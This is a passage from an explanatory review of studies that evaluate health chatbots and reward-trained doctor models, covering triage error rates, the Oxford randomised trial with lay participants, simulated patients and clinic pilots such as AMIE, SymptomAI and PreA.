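Two smaller comparisons found more balanced errors. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 on questions about breathing problems. *Large language models for late-life depression* tested ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese chatbot Doubao. The table shows each study's range across chatbots, as a share of all their answers.

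| Topic | Answers per chatbot | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing problems | 150 | 4.7–13.3% | 5.3–7.3% |
| Depression in older people | 90 | 10.0–22.2% | 7.8–11.1% |

ChatGPT had the lowest rate of both errors in both studies, so its lower under-triage did not come from sending more people to urgent care. Under-triage was much more common among the 50 answers to high-risk breathing questions than across all questions, ranging from 8% for ChatGPT-5.5 to 22% for Grok 4.1.

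The systematic review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* found under-triage of 2 to 17% and over-triage of 8 to 29% in studies of dedicated triage tools. The definitions and the mix of patients differ too much to rank those tools against chatbots.

*CARE-Bench* (2026) points out that a test with a single fixed description cannot show whether a chatbot changes its advice as the patient reveals more. A chatbot might reasonably begin by asking the woman with swollen lips about her breathing, but it should send her to an emergency department once she mentions lisinopril. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose testing this with answers scripted in advance, which would prevent a simulated patient from inventing details. But a script cannot include an answer to every question, and it cannot show whether a real person would act on the advice.

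## Trials in which members of the public consult a chatbot

The 2026 triage tests scored what chatbots wrote, but a real person can still leave out a symptom, overlook the chatbot's warning or decide to wait anyway. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) report an Oxford-led randomised trial that instead scored the decisions of 1,298 adults in the UK.

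Each participant played the patient in up to two of ten scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and revised them until all three agreed on the right course of action: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions they would consider, and a condition on any of their lists counted as relevant. The scenarios also contained unimportant details about the patient's life and medical history, so participants had to work out what to mention.

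Three groups each consulted a different model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Everyone then chose a course of action and named the medical conditions behind their choice. The researchers collected 600 responses from each group and also gave the models the full scenarios with the same two questions.

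| Model | Named a relevant condition when working alone | Mentioned one while talking to a participant | Chose the right course of action when working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

On average, the models working alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. For participants using the models, these figures were less than 34.5% and less than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing a course of action, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs. Participants in all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

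The models' own errors explain much of the poor result for the course of action. Participants who copied the model's choice would have been wrong 44% of the time, compared with about 56% for the actual participants. Models also had a limited advantage over the public in a review of 19 studies by Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025), *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*. Language models chose the right level of care in 58 to 76% of cases and laypeople in 47 to 62%. However, the models that participants used rarely failed to name a relevant condition when given the whole scenario, so most of the loss on that measure occurred in the exchange between the model and the participant.

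### Where the right answer got lost

The loss occurred in two steps. A relevant condition came up in about 69% of the conversations, compared with 95% of the models' answers to the full scenarios. This suggests that the models did not receive all the information they needed from participants. Fewer than 35% of participants then named a relevant condition in their final answer, so at most about half of those whose chatbot had mentioned one went on to name one.

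To see what went wrong, the researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the information needed. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in reply to the model's questions. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which a doctor taking a history would ask about.

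The models also made mistakes. Two gave a correct answer at first, then added wrong ones after the participant added details. Two others focused on a minor term in the message, such as "Saudi Arabia". One recommended calling an incomplete US phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number.

In the most serious example, two participants consulted GPT-4o about bleeding around the brain. Both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o correctly told one to get emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room. CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* attributes this kind of change to slight differences in wording, but these two accounts also differed in an important fact. Only the participant who got the right advice had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. ResidencyRL's simulated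 patients can withhold facts like this until the doctor asks, so training of that kind might help. Still, the symptoms both participants described were alarming enough that GPT-4o should at least have asked how the headache began.

Participants also had trouble recognizing the right answer. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Participants named 1.33 on average, of which 38.7% were relevant, only slightly better than picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random. When asked to explain their choices, two seemed to have treated the chatbot like a person, and one of them said "the AI seemed pretty confident". Others narrowed the conversation themselves with questions such as "Could this be related to stress?"

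Some participants did better. One with the kidney stone scenario reached the right answer after correcting Llama 3, which had misread the symptoms. Another deliberately withheld information, then used it to test the chatbot's suggestions.

### Why simulated participants did not predict the results

Bean and colleagues then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o in place of the human participants. They instructed GPT-4o to act as a patient without medical knowledge, use short and simple language, and invent no symptoms. They adapted this prompt from CRAFT-MD, one of the tests later used on ResidencyRL. The simulated participant consulted one of the three chatbots, then answered the same two questions. The researchers ran each scenario ten times with each chatbot, for a total of 300 conversations.

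| Measure | Models alone | Simulated participants | Human participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | 60.7% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | 57.3% | Under 44.2% |

Simulated participants scored higher than human participants on both measures. The researchers also compared the scores for each scenario to see whether the simulation could still predict which scenarios people would find hard. For the course of action, the slopes of the fitted lines were 0.33 for GPT-4o, 0.31 for Llama 3 and 0.20 for Command R+. A slope of 0.33 means that where simulated participants scored 10 points higher, human participants scored only about 3 points higher. For naming conditions, the slopes were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, so the simulated scores did not indicate which scenarios people would find difficult.

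The simulated participants were also too alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, all ten chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one. A reward based on the simulated patient's choice would therefore often give GRPO no training signal.

The researchers did not test why the simulation failed, but its design suggests some reasons. GPT-4o had the whole scenario in its prompt throughout the conversation, so it could not forget a symptom, and it had no instruction to leave one out. It could also process every line of a long reply, while a person might skim. Its choices of action were about as accurate as the models' own, which suggests that it mostly repeated their advice.

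This simulator's patients had no personalities or disclosure rules. Adding these might have made the first half of the conversation more realistic, because they control what the patient tells the doctor. They would still leave out how well the patient understands, remembers and follows the advice.

The researchers also tested the models on 236 licensing exam questions about the same conditions, but the scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the scenario.

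### What a reward based on the transcript leaves out

Most rewards for doctor models stop at the transcript, the diagnosis or the plan. The trial continued until the user had made a decision. If c is the chance that the conversation contains the right answer and a is the chance that the user then adopts it, the chance of a right decision is roughly

c × a

This calculation leaves out people who reach the right answer without the chatbot's help. For naming a relevant condition, c was about 0.69 and a was at most about 0.5, so their product was at most about 0.35. If better questions raised c to 0.95, the level the models reached when given the full scenario, the product would be 0.48. If clearer advice raised a to 0.75 with the same questions, it would be 0.52. A reward based on the transcript can increase c, but it increases a only if the judge happens to give higher scores to advice that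 people can use.

A judge may well favour the opposite. If a rubric gives credit for including the right diagnosis, a list of five possibilities can earn it even when the reader cannot tell which one matters. A judge also reads to the end of a long reply, but the woman with the swollen lips might take the antihistamine it mentions first and never reach the emergency advice. *CARE-Bench* warns about replies that mix self-care, emergency warnings and follow-up questions. It recommends that chatbots respond to vaguely described symptoms with brief safety advice and specific questions.

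Doctors and laypeople may also disagree about what makes a good answer. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated chatbots' answers to patients' questions. The physicians found clear differences between the chatbots, while the laypeople rated them about equally well. The ChatGPT answers that physicians considered more accurate and complete were harder for laypeople to understand. The groups were small, but the result suggests that rewarding a model for high ratings from physicians could make its advice less clear to patients.

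*Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier German trial that tested only the last step, deciding what to do after reading the advice. In March 2024, 600 people read a description that a real patient had written while deciding whether to seek care. They chose emergency care, a doctor or self-care, then read advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checking app, and chose again. They did not talk to either system, so they could not lose any information by describing the case badly.

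| Correct choices, before → after reading the advice | ChatGPT | Ada |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 54.8% → 54.2% | 53.2% → 64.5% |
| Emergencies | 68.2% → 90.9% | 63.6% → 81.8% |
| Cases that needed a doctor but were not emergencies | 83.8% → 85.7% | 82.8% → 83.4% |
| Cases suitable for self-care | 16.3% → 8.1% | 13.1% → 36.9% |

Ada's advice improved decisions, so people can benefit from advice they only read. ChatGPT's advice did not improve decisions overall, mainly because it discouraged self-care when self-care was right. The two gains in emergencies look large but were not statistically significant, and there were few emergency cases.

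Interviews with 24 people outside the Oxford trial suggest how a list of diagnoses can confuse users. One participant was fairly sure that the case was not urgent until ChatGPT listed the worst possibilities first. Several people who could not reconcile the advice with their own view decided to see a doctor quickly. In the Oxford trial, by contrast, people tended to choose care that was not urgent enough. A confusing answer can therefore lead people to choose care that is too urgent or not urgent enough, and a reward for including every serious diagnosis would not detect these errors.

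The German study also reports how often people adopted correct advice, but its figures are inconsistent. It counts 170 people who initially chose wrongly and then got correct advice from Ada, although only about 141 people in that group initially chose wrongly.

### Acted illness and older models

In the CNA article, Ethan Goh of Stanford University points out that people may talk to a chatbot differently about their own health than about a made-up scenario. Bean and colleagues accept this limit. Their participants did not feel the fear or urgency that real symptoms can cause. They also could not answer a question if the scenario didn't contain the answer, whereas a sick person can check whether it hurts to press on their stomach. But participants had a clear written account of the illness, while real patients have to put their symptoms into words themselves.

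*What's Up, Doc?* (2025) analysed 11,000 real health conversations with chatbots and found that real users, not only people acting as patients, may unintentionally leave out context, which can lead to misleading answers. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that most tests miss this problem because they start with a case that someone has already put into words. It proposes testing whether a model asks the key questions first and corrects a patient's unsafe plan.

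The age of the models is a more serious limitation. Participants used them between August and October 2024, well over a year before the trial appeared in *Nature Medicine*. An OpenAI spokesperson told CNA that the company had since phased out its model used in the trial and that its current models are significantly better at answering health questions. In Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, a GP who worked on the trial replies that studies of newer models suggest the same problems remain.

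Neither reply shows whether people now make better decisions with chatbots. OpenAI cites internal data on the models' mistakes, which does not measure what users do with the answers. The 2026 tests of ChatGPT Health and other chatbots show that newer models still misjudge urgency, but those tests had no human users either. Bean and colleagues expect newer or specially trained models to score higher on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether users would benefit.

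The trial also did not test training on simulated patients. GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ are general-purpose models, and a model trained to take a medical history might have drawn out more of the missing symptoms. The trial provides more direct evidence against simulation, because the researchers compared simulated and human participants on the same scenarios with the same chatbots. They also published the conversations, which developers could use to build simulated patients that omit information and misread advice as often as people do.

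### Chatbots that ask more questions

Google has tested whether people will tolerate more questions from a chatbot. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) used prompt tuning and reinforcement learning to build Wayfinding AI, a chatbot that asks for missing context. They first watched small groups use early versions for their own health questions.

| How the chatbot asked | People who answered its questions |
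|---|---|
| Questions only, for at least four turns | 10 of 10 |
| An immediate answer, then questions | 9 of 10 |
| A longer answer, with questions in varying places | 1 of 10 |

People who ignored the questions often had not noticed them or thought they were optional, and one took them for "rhetorical questions to consider". Yet when asked about length, participants tended to say they valued the longer answers.

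These reply rates affect whether a chatbot should answer and ask in the same message. In the invented antihistamine example, doing both is worth 0.89 if nine in ten users reply and 0.77 if one in ten does, barely more than the 0.76 for answering without asking. The groups were too small to give reliable rates, and the presence of interviewers may have made people more willing to reply. The third group also asked about a wider range of topics. Even so, how a question is presented seems to matter a great deal.

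For the main study, Sayres and colleagues had their chatbot, Wayfinding AI, show its questions in one column and its current best answer in another. They recruited 130 Americans, who each used Wayfinding AI and the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash, in random order, for a health question of their own. Wayfinding AI asked a specific question in 88% of its first replies, compared with 8% for Gemini. When people asked what was causing their symptoms, conversations averaged 5.0 turns with Wayfinding AI and 3.3 with Gemini, so the questions did not drive people away.

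Participants found Wayfinding AI more helpful and better tailored to their situation, but had no clear preference about which chatbot to use next time. The study cannot separate the effect of the training from that of the two-column layout. The researchers told participants not to act on the advice and did not measure whether they understood their condition or knew where to seek care.

A much larger study tested whether asking questions makes a chatbot more accurate. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) invited users of the Fitbit app to describe their symptoms and randomly assigned 13,917 of them to one of five chatbots. All five ran on Gemini with different prompts. One let the user guide the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. Two asked the standard questions of a medical history, and two chose their own questions over several turns.

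Of these participants, 1,228 reported a diagnosis from a healthcare provider, and physicians reviewed 517 of those cases. A chatbot was correct if its first five suggestions included the reported diagnosis. The four that interviewed the user were on average about 28% more accurate than the one that let the user lead, and each did significantly better. The two that asked standard questions were right in 77.5% of cases and the two that chose their own questions in 72.1%, a difference small enough to be chance. One of the four also gave an updated list of possible diagnoses after every message, which did not cancel out the benefit of asking questions.

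Having the chatbot ask questions therefore seems to reduce the first loss in the Oxford trial, where the model didn't get the information it needed. Prompting alone can achieve this. But a list of five suggestions is more likely to include the correct diagnosis than a single answer is, and the reported diagnoses could be wrong. Breda and colleagues scored the chatbots' lists, not what participants concluded from them, so their study does not show whether the second loss has shrunk. A person with a dangerous headache might still read five possible diagnoses and conclude that it is a migraine.

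## Studies with patients who were seeking care

People in the Oxford trial had to decide for themselves what to do after talking to a chatbot. When a chatbot interviews patients before a clinic appointment, a clinician sees them afterwards and can ask about anything it missed. These patients also describe their own symptoms rather than a scenario they have read. But most of the models in such studies relied on prompting alone, and the one model trained with rewards in simulation talked to just 20 patients.

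### AMIE in a Boston clinic

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested AMIE at a large primary care practice at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Between April and November 2025, patients with urgent care appointments chatted with AMIE by text up to five days beforehand. AMIE took a history, summarized it for the patient to correct, and then suggested possible diagnoses to discuss at the appointment. The clinician received the transcript and a summary.

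This AMIE was a different system from the one trained through self-play. It ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with no medical fine-tuning, and the researchers refined its prompts using feedback from clinicians and practice conversations with simulated patients. Halfway through the study, they switched to the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash because replies had become slow. The study therefore tested two prompted models with real patients, and its results don't show whether behavior learned from rewards in simulation carries over.

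A physician watched every chat live by screen sharing, out of the patient's sight. The physician had to stop the chat if someone seemed at risk of harm, if the patient became very distressed or asked to stop, or if AMIE's messages could cause clinical harm. Afterwards, the physician spoke to the patient and corrected any errors.

Of the 114 patients who started the chat, 100 finished it and 98 went on to their appointment. Twelve of the 14 who did not finish had technical problems or did not follow the study's procedure. The other two had come about something different from the complaint in their chart, one about a matter related to pregnancy and the other about a mental health problem, and the study excluded both topics. ResidencyRL's ordinary simulated patients volunteer their main complaint and their worries, so a doctor model trained on them gets little practice with people whose stated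 reason for coming is not the real one.

### No safety stops, but two remarks about emergencies

The supervising physicians never had to stop a chat. With 100 chats, this result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. On three occasions, however, a supervisor added or corrected something:

- One asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, which the patient did not have.
- One clarified when the patient should seek emergency care.
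- One corrected AMIE, which had placed a past operation in the future.

Two of the three remarks concerned escalation, although clinic staff had already screened out everyone who needed emergency care. AMIE sent nobody to an emergency department, and Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that whether it can do so safely with real patients has not been studied. The absence of safety stops is good evidence that AMIE can interview patients with non-urgent problems under supervision, but little evidence of how it would respond to an emergency, such as lip swelling caused by a blood pressure pill.

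Supervision may also have changed how patients behaved. They knew a physician was watching, which probably discouraged them from testing AMIE or arguing with it about something they had read online. Patients using AMIE at home would also have no physician to add a warning it had left out.

### Diagnoses and plans

Three physicians reviewed each patient's chart eight weeks after the appointment to establish the final diagnosis. AMIE had ranked that diagnosis first in 55 of the 98 cases (56%), in its top three in 73 (75% in the paper's rounding) and somewhere on its list in 88 (90%). These figures include near misses. Of the 88 lists, 80 contained the exact diagnosis and eight contained something very close to it.

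AMIE may also have influenced some of the diagnoses used to check its answers. The clinicians received AMIE's list before the appointment, and in 52 cases no test confirmed the final diagnosis. If a clinician adopted AMIE's suggestion and nobody tested it, AMIE would appear to have been right. Its accuracy tended to be higher in those 52 cases, though they may have been easier. It remained high in the 46 cases where a test confirmed the diagnosis, so this influence cannot explain the whole result.

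Physicians who did not know the source of each then compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with those of the clinicians who had seen the patients. Neither the patients nor the clinicians had seen AMIE's plans. The table shows how many of the 98 received the highest rating.

| Aspect | AMIE | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| List of diagnoses | 59 | 66 |
| Appropriateness of the plan | 64 | 74 |
| Safety of the plan | 86 | 87 |
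| Cost-effectiveness of the plan | 66 | 86 |
| Practicality of the plan | 73 | 91 |

Only the differences in cost-effectiveness and practicality were statistically significant. The clinicians had a large advantage because they could examine the patient and read both the medical record and AMIE's transcript. Without an examination, it was reasonable for AMIE to keep more diagnoses open and recommend more tests. The comparison therefore does not show how well either would have done with the same information.

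### What AMIE asked and how patients responded

The evaluating physicians also rated how well AMIE had taken each part of the history. The last column counts cases where they gave no rating, usually because they thought AMIE could reasonably leave that part out.

| Part of the history | Highest rating | Neutral or unfavourable | No rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main complaint | 97 | 0 | 0 |
| Symptoms elsewhere in the body | 96 | 2 | 0 |
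| Earlier illnesses | 83 | 4 | 3 |
| Medicines | 81 | 4 | 4 |
| Family history | 43 | 7 | 43 |

AMIE's ratings were high overall, strongest on the complaint that brought the patient in and somewhat weaker on background, which would include facts like the name of a blood pressure pill. However, evaluators who read a transcript cannot see relevant facts that the patient never mentioned, and the study had no second interview to reveal them.

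Supervisors reported that patients settled into the conversation quickly, and that AMIE could steer rambling patients back to the important details. Older patients often needed much longer because they typed slowly and had long lists of medicines to enter. People over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent care visits, but participants were generally younger, partly because taking part required a laptop or desktop computer.

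Patients rated AMIE lower than the evaluating physicians did on all four measures that both groups scored, including empathy and how well it addressed their concerns. They also rated it lower than patient actors had in earlier AMIE studies. Fewer than half thought AMIE would keep their information confidential or seemed honest and trustworthy. Actors don't share their own medical information, which may explain why real patients trusted AMIE less. If so, a judge that matches the ratings of physicians or actors could still overestimate how much patients will confide.

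### Confidence that rose in the wrong conversations too

After every message, AMIE recorded a list of possible diagnoses with a probability for each. In the 55 conversations that ended with the right diagnosis ranked first, the list became more accurate as AMIE asked more questions. In the others, it was about as accurate at the end as at the start. Part of this contrast arises because the researchers grouped the conversations by how they ended. But AMIE's stated uncertainty fell in both groups, with no significant difference between them.

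This is a reason for caution about process rewards. Murphy and Saenz could reward their model for reducing uncertainty because they had built the cases and could calculate the true probabilities. With real illnesses, a developer might have to use the model's own estimates instead. A reward based on AMIE's estimates would have been about as high when AMIE settled on the wrong disease as when it found the right one.

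### What the clinicians gained

In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, the clinicians said they had not had a chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary before the appointment. In the other 44, they found AMIE's preparation helpful 75% of the time and thought it might have changed what they did 57% of the time. In interviews, they said they could spend less of the appointment collecting facts and more of it checking them.

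The study had no control group, so it cannot show whether these appointments went better than they would have without AMIE. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) acknowledge this in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* and say that Google plans larger studies with controlled comparisons.

### A fixed list of questions as the standard to beat

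In the Fitbit study by Breda and colleagues, the control group used a version of the chatbot, SymptomAI, that let users lead the conversation. Four other versions interviewed users, and all four outperformed it. One of them used a fixed set of questions, in at most six turns, to ask where the symptom was, when it began, how bad it was, what it felt like, how often it came, what made it better or worse, and what risk factors the person had. Another covered the same topics but could skip irrelevant questions.

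Together, these two did at least as well as the two that chose their own questions, so most of the benefit may come simply from asking a sensible set of questions. A model trained by reward in simulation should have to beat a list of sensible questions, not just a chatbot that asks nothing. The study did not test this because it included no reward-trained model.

The evidence about accuracy comes from far fewer people than the roughly 40,000 who enrolled, because only 1,228 completed a conversation and reported a usable diagnosis. The researchers also excluded conversations that Gemini classified as having too little information to support any diagnosis. These were probably more common when users led the conversation, so excluding them may have hidden some of the benefit of having the chatbot ask questions. On the other hand, people who quit partway through an interview are not counted against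 the chatbots that interviewed them.

Some participants had received their diagnosis before the chat and may have described their symptoms the way their doctor had. Others had lived with a chronic illness for years and knew what was relevant. Both groups would be easier to diagnose than someone with a new and puzzling symptom.

Physicians also tried to diagnose the patients from the same transcripts, with SymptomAI's suggestions removed. SymptomAI's odds of including the reported diagnosis in its top five were 2.56 times the physicians'. This is strong evidence that SymptomAI interprets a conversation well. It is weaker evidence about whether SymptomAI asks better questions than a physician, because the physicians could not ask any of their own. The accuracy results also don't measure whether SymptomAI told people how urgently to seek care.

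### How many patients finish the conversation

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) gives one estimate of how often real patients abandon a conversation with a chatbot. The Google study analysed 866 conversations between 802 American adults and a chatbot that helps people prepare for a doctor's visit. Some people used a version with minimal instructions. The others used a version that asked about their symptoms, history and type of appointment, then explained what to expect and suggested questions for the doctor. Both versions ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and differed only in their prompts.

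Only 57.7% of the conversations covered everything the person had chosen to prepare. The dropout rate was 42.5% with the structured version and 41.1% with the ordinary one, so the extra structure does not seem to have made many more people leave. But the structured version asked only for enough context to tailor its help, and more people could drop out of a full diagnostic interview.

Among completed conversations, clinicians judged the preparation comprehensive in 67.2% with the structured version and 50.6% with the ordinary one. They judged that it fitted the patient's circumstances in 98.9% and 90.4%, respectively. In surveys, 73.8% of people felt prepared after using the structured version, compared with 57.0% in the control group. Asking for context before giving advice can thus produce advice that suits the patient better, although the study does not show how much of the improvement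 came from the questions rather than the other steps.

The patients' ratings did not reliably correlate with the clinicians' ratings of the same conversations. Tan and colleagues tested only for correlations stronger than 0.3, so a weaker one is still possible. Still, rewarding a model for clinicians' approval may do little to make patients feel prepared. The study excluded people who were pregnant or had mental health disorders or sexually transmitted infections, and it did not test whether the chatbot recognized emergencies.

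### A short interview before a short appointment

The largest clinic trial took place at two busy hospitals in western China, where patients often see a specialist without a referral. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied 2,069 patients and care partners who were about to see one of 111 specialists. Before the visit, one group talked alone to PreA, a chatbot built on an OpenAI model, and a second group talked to it with help from staff. A third group did not use it. PreA took a history and sent the specialist a report with suggested diagnoses and tests.

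Patients who used PreA without help from staff chatted with it for about 3.5 minutes, in nine turns. Their appointments then averaged 3.14 minutes, 28.7% shorter than the 4.41 minutes without PreA. Including the chat, they spent more time describing their illness, but less time with a doctor. They also rated ease of communication with the doctor at 3.99 out of 5, compared with 3.44 in the control group. Help from staff made no significant difference, so most people could apparently manage a short interview on their own.

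These benefits do not show that PreA asked the right questions. The review *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* points out that the control group's reports contained only age and sex, and that PreA's reports contained much more than a history. Almost any relevant information could have helped a specialist who would otherwise have had none.

Tao and colleagues also compared PreA's reports with the specialists' own notes. The histories largely agreed in 65.8% of cases, and in most of the rest the specialist had written nothing to compare. The specialists had read PreA's report first and might have copied it, but the researchers could not distinguish notes written with PreA's help from notes written without it, which suggests copying was not widespread.

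Before the trial, the team tested a version of PreA fine-tuned on local medical conversations. In simulation, it performed worse than the version they had designed with patients, doctors and community health workers. The researchers argue that a model can learn the shortcuts of an overstretched health system from such conversations. The transcript of a four-minute appointment may leave out questions that the patient needed but the doctor had no time to ask. Developers who use real transcripts to improve simulated patients should therefore be careful about also training the model to imitate the doctors.

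### A reward-trained model with 20 patients

DoctorAgent-RL is the only model in these studies that learned from rewards in simulation and then talked to real patients. Feng and colleagues recruited 20 people, from their twenties to their eighties, who consulted the model online about their own health. They had 15 common types of disease between them. Professional evaluators scored the conversations, and the model's diagnosis exactly matched the true one in 14 of the 20 cases (70%). With so few patients, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 85%.

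An exact match is a stricter standard than the reward used in training, which gave partial credit for shared words:

R_accuracy = 5 × (F1_diagnosis + F1_recommendation)

F1 measures the overlap between the model's words and the correct ones on a scale from 0 to 1. If the model answered "bacterial gastroenteritis" when the patient had viral gastroenteritis, F1 would be 0.5, and the wrong diagnosis would still earn 2.5 of 5 points. The model also gained 1 point for every question the simulated patient answered normally and lost 2 for every question the patient refused to answer. Nine answered questions earned almost as many points as a perfect diagnosis and recommendation. Real patients will politely answer many pointless questions, so an answer is weak evidence that the question was worth asking.

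The 14 correct diagnoses suggest that the model still works when people describe their symptoms in their own words. They do not show that the training helped, because no patients talked to the original Qwen model for comparison. The main text also doesn't explain who established the true diagnoses or whether the patients already knew them. Feng and colleagues report little difference between diseases included in training and those that were not, but with only 20 patients split into two groups, the study could easily have missed a large one.

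The evaluators scored diagnosis, recommendations and the quality of the questions. They did not report whether the model recognized emergencies. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small and that their simulated patients cannot fully reproduce real patients' changing emotions and inconsistent accounts.

### Where the newer reward-trained models stop

Liévin and colleagues write that ResidencyRL still needs prospective validation with real patients. A related Google model for psychiatric interviews is closer to that stage. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) trained Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with GRPO on simulated patients, then compared it with the original model, using the same prompts and tools for both. In the comparison, 32 psychiatrists played the patients because the researchers did not want to expose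 real patients to an unvalidated system.

The psychiatrists decided during each conversation whether the model had built rapport and asked a specific enough question to be told a guarded fact. This allowed more judgement than a simulator's fixed rule about wording. A separate panel of psychiatrists, who did not know which model was which, gave the trained model the higher overall score in 46 of 60 pairs. It improved most in history-taking, especially on earlier illnesses and physical symptoms. Since only the training differed, this is good evidence that skills learned from simulated patients can carry over to conversations with people.

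The trained model also sent a median of 60 messages per interview, compared with 8 for the original. If 2% of patients dropped out at each turn, the same hypothetical rate used for ResidencyRL, 85% would finish the shorter interview and only 30% the longer one. A psychiatrist playing a patient has less reason to give up than someone who is depressed or frightened. The study therefore shows that the model can get more information from people who keep answering, but it does not show how many patients would keep answering.

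Among 256 difficult simulated patients, the trained psychiatric model under-triaged 12.9%, compared with 30.5% for the original. ResidencyRL's training had not reduced under-triage, perhaps because its original model rarely made that error and so had less room to improve. Despite its longer interviews, the trained psychiatric model still left out at least one critical question in 60.6% of a separate set of simulated interviews.

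The table covers the studies with real patients, followed by the psychiatric study for comparison.

| Study | Trained by reward in simulation? | Who the patients were | History-taking | Asking for missing context | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMIE in Boston (Brodeur and colleagues) | No | 98 adults with urgent care appointments | Yes, but with no control group | No, patients expected an interview | No, staff had screened out emergencies |
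| SymptomAI (Breda and colleagues) | No | 13,917 Fitbit users with their own symptoms | Yes, through diagnostic accuracy | Yes, against a chatbot that let users lead | No |
| Visit preparation (Tan and colleagues) | No | 802 adults using a health app | Only enough to tailor the advice | Partly, because the questions came with other help | No |
| PreA (Tao and colleagues) | No | 2,069 patients and care partners at two Chinese hospitals | Partly, through agreement with specialists' notes | No | No |
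| DoctorAgent-RL (Feng and colleagues) | Yes | 20 recruited patients | Yes, but with no comparison model | No | No |
| Psychiatric interviews (Schmidgall and colleagues) | Yes | No real patients; 32 psychiatrists played them | Yes, against the original model | No | Under-triage measured only in simulation |
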